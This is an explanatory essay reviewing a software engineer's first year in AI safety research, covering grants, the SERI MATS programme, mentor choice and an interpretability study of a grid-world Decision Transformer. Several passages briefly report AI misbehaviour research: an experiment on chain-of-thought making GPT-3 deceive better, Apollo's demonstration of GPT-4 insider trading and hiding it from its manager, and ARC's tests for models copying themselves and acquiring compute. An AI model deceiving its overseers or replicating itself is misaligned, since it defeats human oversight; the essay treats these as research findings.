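# Jay Bailey's first year in AI safety research: a software engineer's retrospective

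## The retrospective and the funded study that came before it

*Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* is an essay by Jay Bailey, a software engineer from Brisbane, Australia, about his attempt to move into work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. He posted it on 8 January 2024 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and on LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about AI risk. It is the sequel to *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, posted on the EA Forum on 28 December 2022, in which he described how he had paid for and planned his first months of study. He wrote the second essay because, a year later, strangers were still writing to him about the first, mostly to ask how to get into the field. He warned them that most of the new essay, by word count, is him "flailing around unsure of what to do".

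AI safety is work on preventing serious harm from AI. AI alignment is the part that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Bailey's concern throughout is existential risk, the possibility that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. He moved between two kinds of research, evaluations and mechanistic interpretability. Evaluations, or evals, test what an AI model can do or tends to do, especially dangerous things. Mechanistic interpretability examines a neural network's internal workings to explain how it produces its outputs. He calls evals "AI psychology" and mechanistic interpretability "AI neuroscience" in *About Jay Bailey*, on his website.

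He also uses two borrowed ideas, theory of change and comparative advantage. A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a piece of work is supposed to lead to the intended result, here a lower risk of catastrophe from AI. In economics, the person with a comparative advantage in a task is the one who gives up least by doing it, even if someone else does it better.

In June 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund for projects meant to improve humanity's long-run prospects, approved a grant for Bailey to study full time. Late that year he joined SERI MATS, now called MATS, a programme that places newcomers with an established alignment researcher for some months, and in December it invited him to Berkeley, California, for two months of research. He switched from evaluations to interpretability about two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and worked on interpretability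 for much of that year with a second LTFF grant. In late 2023 he applied for jobs in evaluations and accepted one with the British government body that tests advanced AI. That body began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute and has been the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) since February 2025.

Bailey drew five lessons from the year:

- Keep your theory of change and your comparative advantage in mind, and update both.
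- When you get little done, look at your situation before you blame yourself.
- Try several subfields, and admit it when one isn't working out.
- Go to a programme like SERI MATS because you know what you want from it.
- Several mistakes need not keep you out of the field, though you should know at what point you would give up.

### Getting the money

Bailey had little of the usual preparation. He took a bachelor's degree in computer science, with hardly any mathematics, at a university ranked around 1,000th but with a good record of getting its graduates jobs. He went straight into industry for three and a half years, spending one and a half at Amazon and then two as a senior engineer elsewhere. His other employers were Service NSW, a New South Wales government agency, and Versent, a consulting company where he was a contractor. He knew almost no machine learning, in which programs learn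 patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. He was halfway through fast.ai, a free online course he was taking in his spare time.

Bailey applied for an upskilling grant, which replaces a salary while someone studies full time to enter the field. The LTFF advised that the form should take an hour or two for an applicant who already had a learning plan. Bailey took longer, polishing a plan that he later found was more detailed than necessary, and then spent days agonising over how much to ask for. He gave the fund three figures: 50%, 75% and 100% of his contractor salary at the time. He said that he did not expect the full amount and would have to think about whether to accept half. The fund chose 75% and added a budget for tutoring and for compute, the computer time needed to train and run models. He then published the whole application, including the sums, so that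 future applicants could use it as a guide.

The middle figure looks less like luck given how the fund says it sets grants. In the payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, *April 2023* by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), the managers describe a common rule of thumb, used especially for new and unproven grantees, of offering roughly 70% of what the person would earn in industry. A manager estimates the industry salary for similar work in the same place. If the request is roughly 70% of that salary, the applicant gets what they asked for. If it isn't, the manager may adjust the sum, and is more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. So an applicant who asks only for the least they could live on may well get just that. Bailey avoided this problem by naming three figures, probably without knowing the rule.

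The same report lists his grant at $79,120 in US dollars, though Bailey had applied in Australian dollars. That is about $13,200 a month for the six months of study he owed in return, including tutoring and compute. The grant was large compared with others on the list for six months of study, which came to $50,000, $26,150 and, for one person's self-study budget, $4,524. Much of the spread probably follows from the rule, since a fixed share of industry pay gives more to a senior engineer than to a recent student. The managers defend the rule by arguing that lower offers would push capable people back to industry, and that a grant comes without health insurance, an office or much security. Oliver Habryka, a manager, wrote that he was rethinking the policy after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had taken a good deal of money out of the field. He thought that perhaps the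 fund should pay less and accept losing some talent.

Bailey advised anyone unsure about applying to apply. He could not say what background was enough, because he knew only that his own had been. Bergal and colleagues report that the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications, or 50.0% excluding desk rejections, which managers turned down without a full review. These rates imply that about a quarter of applications were desk rejections. Both rates cover everything the fund considered, from biosecurity to a forecasting website, and the report has no separate rate for people who wanted to study.

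Bailey also applied at a good time. The fund received an average of 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, and it raised its bar at the end of 2022 because there was less money to give. It estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Nobody outside the fund can tell whether Bailey's was among them. His advice still seems right, given that an application took a couple of hours and the median reply came in 29 days, but the percentages don't justify quitting a job first.

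### What he studied

Bailey first planned to learn the mathematics before he built anything. He thought, for instance, that he needed a full course in linear algebra before starting with PyTorch, the software library most researchers use to build neural networks. He showed the plan to AI Safety Support, an organisation that helps people enter the field, and to people at the laboratories where he hoped to work, and their comments led him to drop many of these prerequisites. He learned the mathematics alongside the coding instead, and the linear algebra did prove useful, though only months later.

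Bailey rated his grasp of a first course in linear algebra and some basic probability as solid, but said he had learned single-variable calculus and half of multivariable calculus "poorly".

In machine learning, he began with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He wrote his own working versions of several published reinforcement learning algorithms. He also wrote an explainer of one of them, the deep Q-network (DQN), which trains a neural network to estimate how much future reward each available action will bring. ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers, later used the explainer as teaching material. He then worked through about 75% of the curriculum of MLAB, a machine learning bootcamp for people going into alignment, and built a transformer from scratch. Transformers are the type of neural network behind large language models such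 as GPT.

Bailey paid for tutors in mathematics, reinforcement learning concepts and the MLAB exercises, and he strongly recommends doing so. A grant to a well-paid professional mostly replaces a salary, so tutoring adds little to the cost, and the funder gets more for its money if tutoring speeds up the learning. AI Safety Support held the money for tutoring and compute and gave him a card to spend it with, so that part of the grant wasn't taxed.

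To study alignment itself, he gathered a group to work through AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory reading course. He felt that these discussions helped him most in forming his own views on which research was promising, though he admitted this was intuition, since he couldn't know how he would have done without them. He also founded AI Safety Brisbane, a local discussion group.

Several of the achievements Bailey lists came from the early stage of SERI MATS rather than from the grant, so someone who follows only his study plan should expect to achieve less. These were a second alignment course, a set of workshops, his first small piece of original research on language models, and his reproduction of two known results about prompting. One result was on chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The other was on self-consistency, where one samples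 several answers and takes the most common.

### The hours

Bailey had planned to do about 25 hours a week of deep work, meaning study without distraction. He managed about 20 hours of work a week, most of it deep, with some weeks as high as 30 and others as low as 15. He had worried about motivation, but he did some work every week.

Five months is about 22 weeks, so the total is roughly 440 hours, against a planned 550. Fewer of those hours counted toward the grant, because SERI MATS paid its own stipend and Bailey did not want to be paid twice for the same weeks. At the end of December he estimated that he still owed the LTFF six to eight weeks to make up six months. That leaves 18 to 20 weeks already worked for the grant, or roughly 360 to 400 hours.

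The fund expects its grantees to work full time, about as intensely as they would in a job. Bailey's 20 hours a week look low by that standard, but they include only hours of concentration, and few people with office jobs count their time that way. He mentions the writer Cal Newport's view that four hours of deep work a day is already a high level, which comes to 20 hours over five days. His plan was probably unrealistic. He still felt guilty about falling short of it, and tried to remind himself that results mattered more than hours.

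### The switch to transformers, and the plans that followed

After a couple of months Bailey had reproduced the reinforcement learning algorithms and planned to study the subject further. His forum profile from the period still lists reinforcement learning as what he was working on. But he "could see which way the wind was blowing", which was towards language models. His study plan had set aside a good deal of time for a subfield to be decided later, so he could use it for transformers without departing from what the fund had agreed to.

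This mattered for SERI MATS because the mentor who took him on, Owain Evans, was working on language models. An applicant who had built a transformer could do useful work there without having to start over, as someone who knew only reinforcement learning would have. Bailey thought he probably would not have got in without the change, which is plausible, though it is only his guess about one application. The block of time he left undecided is perhaps the easiest part of his plan to copy.

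In the first post, written before he went to Berkeley, he set out what he would do afterwards. Plan A was a job as a research engineer, someone who builds and runs the experiments, while a research scientist is more responsible for the ideas behind them. He would finish the weeks he owed on the grant while looking for such a job at an alignment organisation or on the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He cared more about spending a couple of years building skills than about having an effect soon.

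Plan B was to apply for another round of funding and do interpretability research independently. He would learn the subject from the teaching materials of Neel Nanda, a researcher whose introductions to it are widely used, and he believed he could start producing interesting findings within three months. Plan C, the last, was distillation, which means explaining other people's research more clearly than they did. He thought there was a more than 50% chance that parts of these plans would change significantly. A year later, in a comment under the retrospective, he said he had also had a loose rule for stopping, which was to leave the field if he could not get a job in it and failed twice to get funding.

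### Paying for such study in 2026

One way into the field for a newcomer in 2026 is through BlueDot Impact, which runs free courses on AI safety and makes grants. By April 2026, its rapid grants programme had made 77 grants totalling a little over $50,000, or about $650 each. Most paid for compute for people running evaluations, training small models or repeating published safety research. That month the programme raised its maximum grant to $10,000 and began to cover events and career support for talented people. It aims to decide in about five working days, and may ask for a short call about requests above $5,000. Applicants should belong to BlueDot's community, which includes course participants, alumni and facilitators, and should be able to show work already in progress and a specific cost that is holding it up.

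This is a different kind of help from Bailey's 2022 grant. At that grant's monthly rate, $10,000 would have lasted about three weeks. BlueDot also offers career transition grants, which, judging by their name, better suit an engineer who wants to leave a job and study. A sensible order might be to take a course, use a small grant to finish one project, and ask for a salary only after that.

BlueDot's courses are selective too. It rejects more than half of the applicants to its AGI strategy course, an introduction to advanced AI and its risks, although anyone can read the materials online. BlueDot says it looks for people who are already doing something, and that dozens of applications in every round contain no plan more specific than applying for fellowships. An applicant with a study plan as detailed as Bailey's, which he thought he had overdone, would avoid that problem.

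## Choosing a mentor and a topic at SERI MATS

In late 2022, applicants to SERI MATS mainly applied to particular mentors. Each mentor ran a "stream" built around one research agenda and set selection questions for it. In its call for Bailey's cohort, MATS (2022) named 17 mentors and set a deadline of 24 October. Successful applicants trained online for six weeks, at 10 to 20 hours a week. A selected group then did eight weeks of full-time research in Berkeley, from 3 January to 24 February 2023, and met their mentors for an hour or two a week. Scholars received $6,000 for the training and $16,000 for Berkeley, also from the LTFF.

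The programme is now much larger. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year (MATS, 2026), and its *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that cohort. Applicants first choose among seven broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory or biosecurity. They apply to individual streams only after a first screening and, on the empirical track, one or two tests. Mentors then rank applicants, applicants rank streams, and MATS uses both rankings to match them. Applications open on 17 December 2026 for the summer 2027 cohort, which offers a stipend of $19,200, $24,000 of compute, and free housing and food.

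MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied in summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) received offers. Language models did the first screening and scored applications against rubrics, although MATS forbids applicants to write with such models unless a form or test allows it. The scoring removed about 60% of those who had passed the first screen, before any mentor reviewed them. An applicant like Bailey, whose greatest strength was a fit with one mentor's current work, would now have to pass the scoring first.

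MATS counts 631 participants since late 2021 in *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, and says that 75% of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In January, MATS (2026) had put the share at about 80%. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* by utilistrutil (2024) reports a separate survey of the first four cohorts, which include Bailey's, and found that 78% of respondents were doing alignment work. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the true share could be anything from about 36% to 90%. None of these figures measures how many alumni would have entered the field without MATS.

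### Two offers

Bailey applied to a wide range of mentors who might take him and whose work seemed at least somewhat relevant to his skills or interests. Beth Barnes and Owain Evans both accepted him.

Barnes led the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley. The project was later called ARC Evals and is now a separate organisation, METR. Bailey writes in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* that he thought the project had a poor theory of change. Evaluators might produce a frightening demonstration of an AI system doing something bad, but governments didn't seem to care, and he doubted that AI companies would care enough to act. He chose Evans, who worked on aligning language models. Bailey didn't think this work addressed the hard parts of the alignment problem, but he thought it could help if language models grew into artificial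 general intelligence, AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

He seems to have judged Barnes's work more strictly than Evans's. He asked whether anyone in power would act on an evaluation, but he doesn't mention asking whether anyone would use what Evans's group found, even though companies that ignored a frightening demonstration might well ignore an alignment result too.

His premise about the companies was wrong when he made the choice. Barnes's group was already working on evaluations of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), dated 17 March, days after the release, covered both GPT-4 and Claude, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The group was looking for what METR describes as autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself to other servers and obtain more computing power without help. The method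 was partly manual. In *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models*, Barnes (2022) advertised for contractors to play the part of the environment, as in a text-based game, while a model tried to gain money and copy itself.

Bailey thinks that if he had talked to both mentors before choosing, he might have learned that at least one company took evaluations very seriously. Barnes may not have been free to tell an applicant about an unreleased OpenAI model, but the group's aims were public. ARC said in a hiring notice that it wanted to create measures that companies could make commitments around. For instance, a company might promise not to train a larger model after reaching some level of capability until it had also reached some level of alignment. ARC also said in the notice that the project was taking SERI MATS fellows. This plan depends much more on companies making promises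 in advance than on a demonstration alarming a government. Bailey could still have doubted that companies would keep such promises, but that objection would have addressed ARC's actual plan.

The work was also open to people like him. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, another MATS alumnus, worked as a contractor for Barnes's group, testing GPT-4 before its release.

Bailey's other error was failing to foresee how much GPT-4 would change what the public and governments were willing to take seriously about AI. He rightly forgives himself for this, since he couldn't have looked it up, whereas he could have learned ARC's aims in an afternoon. The public reaction later helped change his mind about evaluations.

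### Eight weeks in Berkeley

Evans was more hands-on than Bailey had expected. He wanted the scholars to form teams and work on a series of his projects under his supervision, but the projects weren't quite ready when the scholars arrived. The programme lasted only eight weeks, so each week of waiting took up an eighth of it. MATS has since lengthened the research phase, to 12 weeks in summer 2026, and gives every fellow a research manager whose job includes getting stalled projects moving. Delay is still normal, though. In the largest group of streams that summer, researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere pitched projects at the start, and fellows had about a week to try some out before receiving their assignments in the second week.

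Bailey spent much of his time on mathematics. Many of the people around him wanted to solve the whole alignment problem, including the parts they considered hardest, and he adopted the same ambition. He already half knew that this kind of theory was not his comparative advantage, but he did not want to face the implications. He was a software engineer competing with people who had pure mathematics degrees and had been to international olympiads. Focusing on mathematics was also a step back, since he had already given up on putting it before coding and was aiming for a job as a research engineer.

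The scoring formula MATS used for its empirical track in summer 2026 gives an idea of the skills such work requires. Research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Within technical execution, machine learning engineering counted for half, software engineering for 30% and mathematics for 20%. Mathematics was therefore worth 7% of the total score, and the two kinds of engineering together were worth 28%. These weights would be wrong for a theory stream, which Bailey was not in.

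### The experiment he did not publish

While they waited for projects, Bailey and another scholar tested whether chain-of-thought prompting made GPT-3 better at deceiving. They found that it did and wrote up the result, all within a day or two. Bailey gives no details of the task or the number of trials, so the finding is only anecdotal. He found the speed extremely exciting and imagined that working at a startup must feel like that.

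Evans feared the result would help people make AI more capable and asked them not to publish. Bailey thought the danger was smaller but agreed because Evans was the mentor. After that, he was less willing to push his own ideas. He blames himself for this more than he blames Evans, reasoning that a failed experiment would have left him with just as little to publish.

A commenter on LessWrong defended Evans, arguing that publication might help people with ordinary paid access to the best models do more damage, but would bring little benefit. The commenter thought that OpenAI had probably run such experiments already, and that alignment researchers, especially those working on interpretability, probably couldn't build on the result.

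The argument about benefit is weaker than it looks, because Barnes's group was trying to find out what dangerous things language models could do and would have had an obvious use for the finding. The risk was probably small too, since chain-of-thought prompting was already public and two newcomers had needed only a couple of days to apply it to deception. Evans had reason to be cautious, because nobody can take back a published result, but perhaps he could have let the pair share their write-up privately with evaluators instead.

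Bailey had turned down evaluations because he saw no use in frightening demonstrations, but the work he most enjoyed in Berkeley was a small evaluation that could have become such a demonstration. He doesn't remark on the contrast. His enjoyment was early evidence about which work suited him, but he went home to study interpretability instead.

Bailey says he felt free to describe the experiment a year later because Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception, had shown an improved version at the AI Safety Summit. At that summit, which the British government held in November 2023, Apollo presented a demonstration in which GPT-4 played a stock trader, traded on an inside tip and then hid this from its manager. The two experiments are related because GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before acting. But "improved version" is a loose description, since Apollo was asking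 whether a model would deceive someone without being told to, while Bailey was asking whether written reasoning made deception more effective.

### Joining without a plan

Bailey partly blames his disappointing two months at SERI MATS on how he applied. He says his goal had been to get into the program, when it should have been to do good research in a particular subfield. He applied to whoever might take him, so he was not very excited about the work he got. He advises a more focused application.

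The evidence is mixed on whether focusing on one application improves the chance of getting in. MATS told Bailey's cohort that one strong application might be worth more than moderate applications to several streams. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) supports this. Its author spent 20 to 25 hours answering questions for nine streams, got into one, and recommends applying to three to five. But MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* reports that in summer 2026 mentors ranked 5.5% of applicants to one or two streams, 18.7% of applicants to three to five, and 29.5% of applicants to 16 to 20. MATS attributes most of this to stronger applicants applying more widely and calls the remaining effect small, but its own coefficients, 0.28 for the number of streams and 0.19 for the applicant's quality score, don't support that. SPAR, another mentored research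 programme, tells people to apply to lots of projects. In autumn 2025 it accepted 13% of those who made one or two applications and 33% of those who made six to ten, though these rates aren't adjusted for applicant quality.

Applying widely probably helped Bailey, who got two offers, but he lacked a good way to choose between them. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who also applied widely, interviewing with twelve mentors and receiving five offers, but who learned about the various research areas along the way. That applicant eventually took a different opportunity.

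Bailey also gained a good deal from the programme without planning to. SERI MATS encouraged its scholars to visit the offices of Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, where he met Joseph Bloom, his collaborator for much of the following year. In a testimonial on the MATS website he calls the programme "an excellent environment to get productive work done", which is hard to reconcile with the retrospective. It is easier to believe his more specific claims that he made connections, got funding for the project with Bloom, and went further in hiring processes than he had before. Marius Hobbhahn, who was in the same cohort and now runs Apollo, says that Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS, because MATS let the founders get to know each other and see each other's research before committing to anything.

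Other participants' answers fit this. MATS found that only 38% of scholars in its winter 2023–24 cohort considered mentorship the most valuable part of the programme. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. People who answer such surveys tend to be the successful ones, but they still named a stronger résumé almost as often as skill, even though MATS advises people who mainly want a line on their résumé to reconsider applying.

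Bailey's lesson is therefore sound for anyone who wants to produce research in a few months, but too strict for someone who mainly needs to meet people. He allows for this, saying only that it is worth thinking twice before attending for general reasons.

### What to ask a mentor

An applicant with an offer, or an interview, could ask about most of what went wrong for Bailey:

- Who is meant to use the results, and has any company or government already asked for them or agreed to act on them? A mentor bound by confidentiality can still say whether the answer is yes.
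- What will the project be on the first day? If it isn't ready, what should a scholar do in the meantime?
- Who chooses the project? In summer 2026 one MATS stream on cybersecurity assigned the direction, while the mentor of another, on controlling untrusted AI systems, offered several projects and also took scholars' own ideas.
- Which skills will the work use in an ordinary week, and for which of them is the mentor taking this applicant? A software engineer who hears "engineering" can leave the mathematics textbook at home.
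- If a scholar finds something outside the assigned project, who decides whether to publish it? If it has to stay private, can the scholar still show it to other researchers or to an employer?
- What did the last few scholars do each day, and would they talk to an applicant about it? Someone who finds the answer dull should probably take the other offer.

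## Interpretability research and finding a useful role

Bailey became interested in mechanistic interpretability while in Berkeley and began studying it when he got home to Brisbane. Doing such research independently had been his plan B in his first post. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, he explains that it was the only line of research that seemed both open to someone like him and likely to be useful even if alignment turned out to be fairly hard. He still endorses that reasoning, given what he knew then, although the work did not go very well.

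Bailey was right that a newcomer could get into interpretability. Neel Nanda, whose teaching materials he followed, now runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In July 2025 Nanda told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the field has better tutorials than newer areas of AI safety, and that beginners need less computing power than in most machine learning research. He said they need only basic linear algebra and good intuition, not the skills of a mathematics olympiad. Bailey had prepared with *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a rigorous textbook that taught him the important concepts very well, but he thinks it took far more time than he needed.

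His other reason has held up less well. Nanda said his own view had moved from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". He no longer expects interpretability to show reliably that a model isn't deceiving people, which would be its most important use if alignment is hard, but he still thinks partial understanding helps with testing and monitoring. In December 2025, Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. The team chooses those problems partly by comparative advantage.

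Similarly, Anthropic's team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss something. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the field is starting to feel exciting again now that researchers have stopped hoping for one master technique, but is also "more intimidating than ever" because of the jargon. Someone starting today would find it easier than Bailey did to explain what the work is for, but would have more to learn first.

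### The two-week sprint

Before applying to SERI MATS again, Bailey asked Nanda whether a second round made sense. Nanda replied that he would teach quite different things and that Bailey could probably still benefit from having a mentor. Bailey applied only to Nanda's stream this time. Applicants then had to do a two-week research sprint with a teammate.

Bailey's teammate was much younger, "quite brilliant", and already had a project in mind, which Bailey went along with. They lived in different time zones, so the teammate started each day's work, the two met midway through, and Bailey carried on until the end. Bailey was always a day behind someone who had also been thinking about the problem for longer, though the arrangement might suit two people who know a project equally well.

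After a week, the teammate was clearly doing most of the work. He decided that they should each build alone on what they had so far and submit separate results. When he told Nanda, he didn't say which of them felt he had been doing most of the work. Bailey had no idea how to continue alone and gave up on the sprint after a couple of days. The teammate got into the programme.

Bailey calls the split the best thing that could have happened to him. If his partner had gotten them both in, he would have spent two more months struggling with the same kind of work, probably unproductive and miserable. He concluded that he wasn't really suited to interpretability research, and that the project itself wasn't the problem.

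That was a lot to conclude from a few days working alone on someone else's idea, after a week of trying to catch up. It also partly conflicts with his own lesson that people should look at their situation before they blame themselves. Nanda now advises beginners to start with tiny two-week projects and says that abandoning one is fine if they are learning. By that standard, Bailey's sprint was a fairly normal beginning. The following months, which he had already committed to interpretability, provide stronger evidence about his fit.

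### The MemoryDT project

Before the sprint ended badly, Bailey had accepted a second LTFF grant for six months of interpretability work with Joseph Bloom, whom he had met through SERI MATS. The size of this grant is unclear, because Bergal and colleagues' list of grants, which runs to April 2023, includes only Bailey's 2022 study grant. The list also includes $50,000 for Bloom in February 2023, for six months of research on the same type of model. Thomas Larsen, the manager who assessed Bloom's application, liked his first results and thought too few people were studying models of this kind. He also encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs at safety organisations, because he thought people generally get more done there than on their own.

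Bloom was studying Decision Transformers, which learn from recordings of another program playing a game or doing a task. Each step of a recording contains the reward still to come, the program's observation and its action, and the transformer learns to predict the next action. Because the reward is part of the input, a user can set it high to get good play or to zero to get losing play. Bloom and Bailey hoped to find something like a goal inside such a model, which they thought more likely than finding one in GPT-2, an ordinary language model.

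Bloom and Bailey published their main results in October 2023. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* examines a model with over a million parameters that moves around a small grid. The model starts next to either a key or a ball. It walks forward four squares to the end of a corridor, with a key on one side and a ball on the other, and has to turn towards the object that matches the first one. By then it can no longer see the first object, so it has to use its record of earlier steps.

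The correct turn depends on which object the agent saw first and which side the key is on. If it saw a key and the key is on the left, it should turn left. Changing just one of these facts makes right the correct turn, and changing both makes it left again. This relation, called XOR or "exclusive or", is convenient for research because changing the model's representation of either fact should change which way it turns.

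The model represents each item in view, such as a key on a particular square, as a list of 256 numbers called an embedding. It adds the embeddings together to represent the whole scene. No embedding stands for "the first object was a key", so the model had to form that concept in training. Bloom and Bailey looked for it by grouping embeddings that pointed in similar directions. One group contained the embeddings for keys and balls on squares where the agent would see the first object, whether at the start, when looking back or after turning early.

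They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Two directions accounted for 85.12% of the variation in this group. The first, which accounted for about 60%, separated keys from balls wherever they were, so it seemed to be the model's representation of the first object. They could not find a clear meaning for the second. These percentages are less impressive given that the group had only six embeddings, which can vary in at most five directions. The more important test was whether changing this feature would change the model's behavior.

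For that test, Bloom and Bailey left the first object in place and added decoys. If the agent had seen a key, for instance, they put balls on two other squares where it might have seen the first object. They compared the effect on the model's preference for left or right with the effect of swapping the key for a ball. Two decoys mostly produced 80% to 90% of the swap's effect, and 92% at best. The summary at the top of their post says the decoys were as effective as a real change, which slightly overstates the result.

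The effect of a single decoy varied. About half the time, one decoy had roughly half the effect of two, as expected if the effects add up. In one scene, though, a key on one square had 43% of the effect of both decoys, and a key on the other had 3%.

Bloom and Bailey also changed the strength of the feature directly, without adding any objects, and the model's preferences shifted in much the same way. This is good evidence that the decoys worked through that feature. The decoys changed the feature less than a real swap did, which may explain why their effect was smaller. But the model hadn't fully learned XOR. With one arrangement of the key and ball, and the reward set to its maximum, reversing the feature didn't reverse the turn. The decoys also worked on a second model, sometimes with a larger effect than a real swap, although that model was a close variant trained on the same recordings.

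A commenter found the project cool but doubted that it mattered for alignment, because it studied a toy model. Bloom answered that the model shared much of its design and training with large language models, and that its relevance depended on whether small models follow the same rules as big ones. He admitted that researchers know much less about what a large model has seen in training. The commenter's doubt seems fair when applied to the method. Bloom and Bailey knew every object in the grid and what the task required, and they concede in their post that their way of grouping embeddings would probably be insufficient for a language model.

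Bloom did try to take some of the ideas further. In a progress update on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, he describes later work with Matthew Watkins on the language model GPT-J. They found directions that encode which letters a word contains. When they deleted a letter, the model unexpectedly tended to predict a later letter of the same word. So researchers may find a concept inside a model without being able to predict what will happen when they change it.

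In the same update, Bloom writes that he can't claim the two projects did much for alignment or interpretability. The work had gone more slowly than he expected and had produced several negative results before the October post. He had bet that language models would be harder to interpret than they turned out to be. By then he had moved to sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into many separate concepts, and he compared their importance to that of DNA sequencing in cell biology. About eighteen months later, Nanda considered them useful but overhyped. Bailey was therefore trying to establish himself in a field where talented researchers kept having to change direction.

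### A slow start

Bailey and Bloom had planned to work together in Australia, from Brisbane and Melbourne, but Bloom moved to the UK. Bailey then had a lot of trouble getting the project's software to run on his computer. Bloom had made a Docker container, a packaged copy of the software meant to run the same way on any machine, but didn't use it himself. To Bloom's credit, Bailey says, it worked in the end without much tweaking.

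Bailey also struggled to put in the hours. At the time he thought he had a general productivity problem, but he later realised that he hadn't known how to begin the task. His record supports the later explanation. A few months earlier, he had worked steadily during his funded study, when he had a curriculum to follow, and had quickly finished the deception experiment in Berkeley.

When Bailey lacked information, he put off asking for it because he did not want to bother Bloom and assumed that a smarter person would have managed without help. He now thinks this was silly, because someone who needs more context needs it whether or not the gap is their own fault.

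A commenter who had often felt the same way with mentors disagreed in part, and advised him to investigate the feeling before arguing himself out of it. If part of his mind was tracking whether he was helping or hurting the project, the feeling was important information. Both have a point. Bailey should have asked sooner, since waiting helped nobody, but he really was contributing little, and he stopped being a burden only when he and Bloom changed his role.

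Comparing himself with unusually able people can't have helped either. In a comment on the EA Forum copy of *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, Bailey says people mostly see the field's more impressive results and mistake them for average ones. He suggests that a below-average researcher should aim first to reach the median, then to be good, and only then to reach the top.

### Working from the back burner

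Bailey and Bloom eventually found an arrangement that worked. As Bloom did his research, he kept a list of engineering tasks that he wanted done but had put off, and Bailey did them. Bailey writes that the analysis in the October post is "basically entirely Joseph's", but that he himself produced or improved many of the figures.

He explains this by comparative advantage. Bloom was far better at the research and, Bailey suspected, better at the engineering too, at least on this project. Bailey supposes that Bloom could do five times as much research as he could, but only twice as much engineering. In an example with these ratios, Bloom can do five units of research or two of engineering in a day, Bailey can do one of either, each has ten days, and the project needs ten units of engineering.

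| Who does the engineering | Bloom's research | Bailey's research | Total research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Bailey | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Nobody | 50 | 10 | 60 |

If Bloom does the engineering, it takes him five days, in which he could have produced 25 units of research. If Bailey does it, it takes all ten of his days, in which he could have produced only ten units. The pair therefore produce 15 more units of research when Bailey does the engineering, although he is half as fast at it.

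The gain is easily lost if Bloom has to spend long explaining the work. Three days of his time are worth 15 units of research, so three days of explaining would cancel the gain. Bailey says that taking many small tasks kept the explanations short. A large task might have been more satisfying, but it would probably have needed much more of Bloom's attention.

The last row of the table shows another limit, which is that the pair should both do research if the engineering isn't worth doing. In this example, a unit of engineering has to be worth more than one unit of research before Bailey should do it, and more than two and a half before Bloom should. Bloom would sensibly put off tasks between those values, and Bailey can usefully pick them up. Any list of postponed tasks will also include some worth less than one unit of research, so an assistant who works through all of them may be busy without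 being useful. But Bailey's research rate was probably below one when he worked alone, so he didn't give up much by doing the engineering.

### Engineers and coding agents

Bailey thought there was plenty of work in AI alignment for software engineers. AI agents can now do much of what was on Bloom's list, such as tidying code and producing figures. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic writes that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development, and proposes to track how much of its research and development they do.

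Suppose an agent can do the ten units of engineering, but someone has to spend a day instructing it and checking the results. If Bloom does this, he loses five units of research and the pair produce 55. If Bailey does it, they produce 59. Bailey is still the better choice even if he needs four days, because a day of his time would otherwise produce less than a day of Bloom's. The principle still holds, but Bailey has one day of work instead of ten, and a researcher with good agents would need much less of an engineer's time. If Bloom can brief an agent as quickly as he can brief Bailey, and the results are easy to check, he may not need an engineer at all.

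People who can tell whether the code did what the researcher meant are still in demand. MATS was still scoring applicants on their engineering skills in summer 2026, well after coding agents became common. Anthropic has also proposed measuring how well people oversee what AI agents do on its systems, and somebody has to build the tools for that. An engineer who followed Bailey's example today should probably offer to run the agents that clear a researcher's list of small coding jobs, and to take responsibility for finding the agents' mistakes, rather than offer to clear the list by hand.

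### What he meant by "not suited"

A LessWrong commenter on the retrospective questioned Bailey's claim that he wasn't suited to interpretability. The commenter asked whether he lacked interest, conscientiousness or intelligence, and at what odds he would bet that he still wouldn't be competitive after two more years of serious effort. The commenter also asked whether Nanda or anyone else had told him he wasn't suited to it.

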